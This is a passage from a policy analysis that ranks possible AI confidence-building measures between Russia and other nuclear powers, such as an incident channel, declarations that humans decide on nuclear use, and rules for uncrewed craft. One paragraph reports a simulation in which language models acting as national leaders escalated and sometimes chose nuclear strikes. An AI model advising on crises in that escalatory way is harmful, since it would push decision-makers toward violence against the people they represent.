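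Russia called the UN Disarmament Commission "ideally suited" to discussing military AI and wanted the GGE to continue its own work. It opposed a new working group, partly because the UN is short of money, and called the REAIM summits "destructive". It also wanted the agenda to be based on documents that all states support. That would exclude the General Assembly resolutions Russia voted against, which many other governments regard as the natural starting point.

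The Disarmament Commission includes every UN member and works by consensus. It can only make recommendations, but it sometimes agrees on them, as it did on confidence-building for conventional weapons in 2017 and for outer space in 2023. In 2019 it could not hold its formal session because Russia objected that the United States had not given a Russian delegate a visa. The commission could plausibly produce a glossary or voluntary guidelines, but it is poorly suited to setting up a link between two military headquarters.

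On nuclear issues, Moscow wants to start by talking to Washington. Two days before the November summit in Shenzhen, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia and the United States should be the first to discuss arms control, RIA Novosti reported. By contrast, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expresses doubt that the old two-power model can work for three nuclear peers and looks for proposals that Beijing could support. A measure that starts between Moscow and Washington and is open to China later would have the best chance of satisfying both positions.

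Russia insists in the working paper on voluntary exchanges, but that position could change. It has accepted binding duties to share information with the United States before, and it still observes some of them.

### What happened to the Cold War agreements

| Agreement | What it requires | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Accident measures, 1971 | Immediate notice of nuclear accidents, and of unidentified objects or interference detected by warning systems if they could lead to nuclear war | Never cancelled |
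| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Warships and military aircraft avoid collisions and do not simulate attacks on each other | Never cancelled; renews every three years |
| Launch notification, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Russia said in 2023 that it would keep observing it |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | Restraint near borders, with lasers, in areas of special caution and towards command networks | Never cancelled, but its current use is unclear |
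| Joint warning centre, 2000 | American and Russian officers share data on missile launches at a centre in Moscow | Never opened |

Russia kept sending the launch notices through the worst period in its relations with the United States since the Cold War. When it suspended New START in 2023, its Foreign Ministry said the notices would continue. In November 2024, Russia warned Washington about 30 minutes before firing Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, even though the 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range. It sent the warning through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent link between the two governments. Russia presumably did this for its own protection, because American satellites would detect the launch and somebody might mistake it for a nuclear attack.

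Advance notice of a launch is useful only if it reaches the radar operators. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the radar crew, who reported a possible missile. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear suitcase.

The joint warning centre was a more ambitious attempt to solve this problem. Russian officers had sat with Americans in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case the millennium computer bug caused false alarms. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow. The two governments then argued over taxes and liability, and later over missile defence, and the centre never opened. Russia might benefit from it more today, if its warning satellites are failing as Podvig suspects. But a new type of message on a link that already works would be harder for either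 government to stall than a centre that needs a building, a budget and a joint staff.

### A declaration that people decide on nuclear use

Four of the five official nuclear powers have now said publicly that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, though in different words:

| Date | Who | What people will control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons, under human political control at all times |
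| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The joint Western statement was a paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, and the other two Western texts set out national policy. Biden and Xi affirmed their shorter version in Lima. None of these texts is a treaty, which is probably why Perry World House writes that governments easily disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have made no formal commitments against one.

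The word "informing" makes the Western version much broader than the American-Chinese one. Read strictly, the Western version requires human control over the early-warning software a president uses to judge whether an attack is under way. The American-Chinese wording from 2024 would allow a president to make the decision after relying entirely on a program's advice.

That gap matters because an AI adviser could push a crisis in a dangerous direction. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The models are now old and the world was invented, so the experiment is weak evidence about any system in use, but it shows why control over the final decision may not be enough.

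Russia could accept the narrow wording without changing anything, because its doctrine already leaves the decision to the president. The drafters would still have to account for Perimeter, because officers at a reserve command post may give the order if the leadership is dead. Russia could truthfully promise that "people" will decide, but perhaps not that the president will.

The broader wording would be more useful, but it would be harder to get Russia to accept. Russian specialists want neural networks to process radar data, and Moscow might see a rule on "informing" as interference in how it builds its warning system. Moscow also likes to keep opponents uncertain about its procedures.

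Other countries would gain an official Russian commitment in place of remarks by generals, and a text to quote if Russia later announced an automatic system. They would not learn what the software does, and a Russian president could technically keep the commitment while approving the only option a program had prepared.

### Has Russia agreed to join?

Russia has not publicly joined any of these declarations. In 2025 it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, although it may have objected to the forum more than to the principle. The Western-backed REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024 endorsed human control over actions concerning nuclear use, but the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and China did not sign (Fortune, 2024).

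Russia's position seemed to shift in November 2026. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), Russia was discussing a mutual commitment with China and the United States to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Ukraine and North Korea had largely dropped off the agenda for the Shenzhen summit, so the negotiators were focusing on subjects where they might agree. The Russian state news site Vesti.ru also carried the story, but both accounts rely on unnamed sources who spoke to the *South China Morning Post*, so they do not confirm each other.

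Peskov himself confirmed only that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament, and he said that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) ("SCMP learned of talks between China, Russia and the US on AI").

The leaders' declaration of 19 November does not mention AI. In Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. China and the Kremlin released the document. Trump flew home without commenting on the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026).

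It is unclear whether any draft mentioned AI and, if one did, who removed it. Russia is an obvious candidate because it was the only one of the three countries that had never endorsed the principle. But China may have wanted to keep anything specific about nuclear weapons out of a three-way text. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, that China had avoided committing to trilateral nuclear negotiations it considers unfair. The Trump administration may also not have wanted to repeat a Biden commitment.

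Russia has therefore reportedly discussed the idea and has not publicly rejected it, but it has not agreed to it. Its answer could depend on who proposes the wording. In 2023 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov dismissed Western statements about the size of nuclear arsenals as pressure on Russia and China, according to Gulf Today's *Moscow says G7 nuclear rhetoric intended to pressure Russia China* (2023). Wording that China had already accepted would be harder for him to dismiss as pressure on the two countries.

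### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have moved ahead of Russia here. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a channel for incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

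In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had discussed AI over dinner. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. As Voice of America reported in November, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. An oral agreement is weak evidence of a commitment, since each government can later describe it differently.

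Russia is not part of the American-Chinese channel, but it and the United States could easily set up a similar one. The 1971 agreement already requires each country to report at once if its warning system detects unidentified objects or signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could carry the messages. The two governments would only need to agree on a standard form for reporting incidents that involve software.

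Suppose a Russian reconnaissance drone loses its radio link over the Baltic Sea and its navigation software steers it toward the Polish coast. The Russian duty officer sends a message with the drone's type, last known position, course, remaining fuel and whether it is armed. Polish forces may still shoot it down, but they have a reason to treat it as one stray aircraft instead of the start of an attack.

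This fits Russian practice well, as the Oreshnik warning showed, and Russia would decide for itself what to report. But an officer might hesitate to send a message that looked like a confession, because Russia treats responsibility as central. Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that Russia consistently stresses the human role in military AI and the responsibility of individuals and states for incidents. The form could therefore state that a report does not admit fault.

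The channel could also give an attacker an excuse. A government could send a drone across a border on purpose, blame the navigation software and see how the other side reacts. Anyone who has read about reflexive control would think of this immediately. The excuse would become less believable if one side used it often, and a sealed log could support an honest report, but the first false message might well be believed. A true message could also fail to reach the radar operators, as happened in 1995.

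A doubtful explanation would still be better for the recipient than none, as long as nobody has to believe it. The channel adds information without removing any option to respond.

### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because it dealt with seamanship. American and Soviet captains had been maneuvering dangerously near each other's ships, and the two navies agreed to keep clear, use common signals and stop aiming weapons at each other in mock attacks. Officers from both sides were supposed to meet every year to review complaints.

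The agreement does not clearly cover drones, because it defines aircraft as "manned" and a warship as a vessel with a crew. In March 2023 a Russian fighter intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. The United States said the fighter hit the drone's propeller and forced its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact and complained that the drone had entered an area Russia had closed because of the war.

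Software adds the problem of speed. In December 2026, RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* ("The Economist warned of the risk of wars that people will not have time to stop") summarised a warning that a clash between two armies using AI could escalate before people understood what was happening.

The rules would have to be in the software as well as in the officers' orders, because boats could collide before an operator has time to intervene safely. Suppose two uncrewed boats approach head-on, each at 40 knots (about 20.6 metres per second). If they detect each other at 2 kilometres, they will collide in about 49 seconds. If an operator needs 30 seconds to notice, decide and send a command, the boats will be less than 800 metres apart when they receive it. If both navies had programmed their boats to turn away at 1 kilometre, the boats would start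 turning after about 24 seconds, before either operator's command arrived.

A useful set of rules might require each craft to keep a minimum distance, carry markings, avoid simulated attacks and turn away if it loses its link. These rules would suit Russia's emphasis on preset limits, and each navy could write its own code. Few other measures on the list would let each side find out so quickly whether the other was complying, because here its own sensors would record every close pass.

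The war makes agreement difficult where the rules would be most useful. Russia believes that American drones over the Black Sea collect intelligence for Ukraine, so it has little reason to accept rules against harassing them. It has also used close passes to warn crewed ships, as in 2016, when its jets flew within about ten metres of the American destroyer *Donald Cook*. The rules could not cover Ukrainian sea drones, because these are attacking the Russian fleet in an armed conflict. Starting in the Pacific or the Arctic would be more realistic. An opponent could also jam or deceive the sensors a craft uses to keep its distance, and then blame the craft's operator for letting it come too close.

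### A pledge to leave nuclear command alone

Each side would pledge not to hack, jam or feed false data into the other's nuclear command and early-warning systems. Russia has more to gain from this measure than from any other, because its doctrine lists disruption of its nuclear response as a possible reason for nuclear use and its theorists worry about threats to their command networks.

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities is a partial precedent. It bars the two armed forces from interfering with each other's command networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. It applies in peacetime and was meant mainly for troops operating near one another. New START's ban on interfering with the satellites that each side used to check compliance lapsed with the treaty in February 2026, so a new pledge would also partly replace that ban.

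The other side would gain the same protection, along with a clear understanding that some networks are off limits, which might discourage an ambitious cyber unit from exploring them. However, Russian theory treats disabling an enemy's command as one of the main purposes of information confrontation, so Russia could hardly accept a ban that covered all military headquarters. The ban would have to be limited to nuclear command and missile warning.

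That limit is hard to define because the same satellites and communication lines often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An early-warning satellite that detects nuclear missiles will also detect Russian missiles heading for Kyiv. Russia might argue that such a satellite is a legitimate target in a conventional war.

Detection is an even bigger problem. A spy who copies files from a network and a saboteur who prepares to disable it may get in the same way, so the victim cannot easily tell them apart. Neither government is likely to give up such spying. The pledge also would not bind third countries. Ukrainian drones hit Russian early-warning radars in 2024, and the United States cannot make commitments on Ukraine's behalf. If Russia insisted that the United States prevent such strikes, talks on the pledge would turn into an argument about the war.

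### A glossary

In 2015 the five official nuclear powers published a shared glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms, with China leading the work. A similar glossary for military AI would help, because Russian and English divide the meanings of "control" differently, and states have not yet agreed what it means for a human to be "in" or "on" the loop. The problem is getting worse, as CBS News reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September to call the technology "super intelligence", while the rest of the world still negotiates about "artificial intelligence".

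Brazil has suggested using a technical standard as a building block for confidence-building, in a paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The standard, from the engineering association IEEE, is an ontology, a formal list of concepts and how they relate to one another. Perry World House notes that commercial AI standards are already partly public, so diplomats can refer to them more easily than to secret programmes.

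Russia might welcome a Brazilian proposal more than a European one. But the IEEE standard is for "ethically driven" robots, and Russia opposes bringing ethics into the talks. IEEE is also based in the United States.

The greater danger is that Russia would accept the glossary and nothing else. In its working paper, Russia calls any discussion of prohibitions "premature" until states have a common basic language. Under a consensus rule, a delegation that disliked the next stage could delay it for years by arguing over the definition of "autonomy". Some practical measures don't require a full glossary. An incident form, for example, needs only a dozen words that the duty officers on both sides understand. Other governments should therefore discuss terms and practical measures together, and not agree to finish the glossary first.

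### Exchanging practice on weapon reviews

Of the possible confidence-building measures, Russia has come closest to proposing that states describe how their lawyers and engineers check new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. States would not have to disclose any results. The United States could take part too, since it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy even though it never ratified the protocol.

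A good exchange would cover more than who is responsible for reviewing weapons. Governments could compare how much retraining they think makes a neural network a new weapon that needs another review, or which tests they repeat after an update. They could explain their reasoning with an invented case, such as a drone that learns to recognise a new vehicle, to avoid discussing a real system. Smaller armies that buy AI weapons from abroad might learn the most.

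Asking Russia to explain how it reviews weapons would tell other countries little about the weapons themselves. A delegation could present an excellent procedure that its army ignores, and other countries could not ask to see a review that had stopped a weapon. Still, Russian reviewers would have to prepare an answer, and some might find they did not have one. Russian specialists have asked for better certification, so they would have domestic reasons to use what they learned.

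### Notice of large autonomous exercises

An exercise with hundreds of drones near a border could look like the first wave of an attack. Russia has agreed to give advance notice of other kinds of exercise. A 1989 agreement requires at least 14 days' notice of a major strategic exercise with heavy bombers. In October 2022, eight months into the full-scale war, Russia told the United States in advance about its annual nuclear exercise.

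Russia's record on conventional exercises is worse. Under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement, states must invite observers when an exercise involves 13,000 or more troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, a figure many Western governments did not believe. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the yearly information on its forces that the document requires.

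A threshold for autonomous exercises would be easier to evade. If the rule applied to 100 or more autonomous drones, an army could fly 500 and say that people were piloting them. Observers on the ground could not tell whether this was true, because autonomy may be only a setting in the software. Requiring notice of any exercise with more than a certain number of drones, piloted or autonomous, would avoid this problem. But Russia now uses drones in so much of its training that it would probably see such a rule as requiring it to continually report its preparations for the war.

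### Are promises that nobody can check worth having?

Critics can argue that such pledges let a government appear restrained without changing what it does. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, makes this complaint about the Shenzhen text, which he says mostly protects its signatories from accountability or repeats a vow that Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. Russia's conduct is strong evidence for this criticism. It joined the other four official nuclear powers in repeating that vow in January 2022, invaded Ukraine the next month and then made nuclear threats.

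The objection can be put in numbers, which are invented here. Suppose observers think there is an 80 percent chance that a government will keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. A government that means to do so would sign a declaration 95 percent of the time. One that secretly plans to automate would sign 90 percent of the time, because signing costs it almost nothing. After the government signs, the chance that it will keep people in charge is:

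(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

Russia's signing of a declaration has changed the estimate by one percentage point, which is too little to justify relaxing.

Defenders can accept this calculation because they expect the pledge to work in other ways, such as by shaping procedures inside a government. An official promise that people decide gives Russian officers something to cite when a contractor offers to remove a step from the chain, and it can also enter manuals, training and specifications for new equipment. Perry World House argues that the military effects of AI depend more on organisations and their routines than on any one model. It also thinks that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for agreements made now to influence systems that will take years to settle. If so, a promise made before Russia rebuilds its command software is more useful than one made afterwards.

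A pledge also gives other governments a standard to cite when they complain about Russia's conduct. In 2023 the G7, in a text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called on Russia to recommit "in word and deed" to the January 2022 statement. The complaint was stronger because Russia had signed that statement. The benefit was modest, since the complaint did not stop Russia's nuclear threats or its deployment of nuclear weapons in Belarus.

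The defenders' case is strongest for pledges that people must regularly act on. For example, the duty officers who handle launch notices practise the procedure whether or not their presidents are talking to each other. A declaration on nuclear use has no such routine. It would be better with one, such as a yearly meeting at which officers explain how a person confirms a warning.

### Ranking the measures

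The order below reflects both how likely Russia is to agree to each measure in the next few years and how much good the measure would do. The order is a judgement, and a ceasefire in Ukraine could move the rules for uncrewed craft to the top.

| Rank | Measure | Would Russia accept it? | Value to others | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel for AI incidents | Probably | High in a crisis | It can use a link that works in wartime. False or undelivered messages are the main risk. |
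| 2 | Declaration that people decide on nuclear use | Probably, in the narrow wording | Moderate | It matches Russian doctrine and a text China has accepted. Nobody can verify it, and it may leave out the software that advises leaders. |
| 3 | Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft | Possibly, away from the Black Sea | High | It updates a proven agreement, and both sides can see violations. The war is the main obstacle. |
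| 4 | Pledge not to interfere with nuclear command and warning | Possibly, if limited to nuclear systems | High if kept | It answers a Russian fear. Spying looks like sabotage, and many systems also serve conventional forces. |
| 5 | Exchange of weapon-review practice | Very likely | Low to moderate | Russia has suggested it. States would describe procedures without showing that they follow them. |
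| 6 | Shared glossary | Very likely | Low alone | It would prevent some misunderstandings, but Russia could use it to delay everything else. |
| 7 | Notice of large autonomous exercises | Unlikely during the war | Moderate | Armies could evade it by calling their drones piloted, and Russia has abandoned similar exchanges in Europe. |
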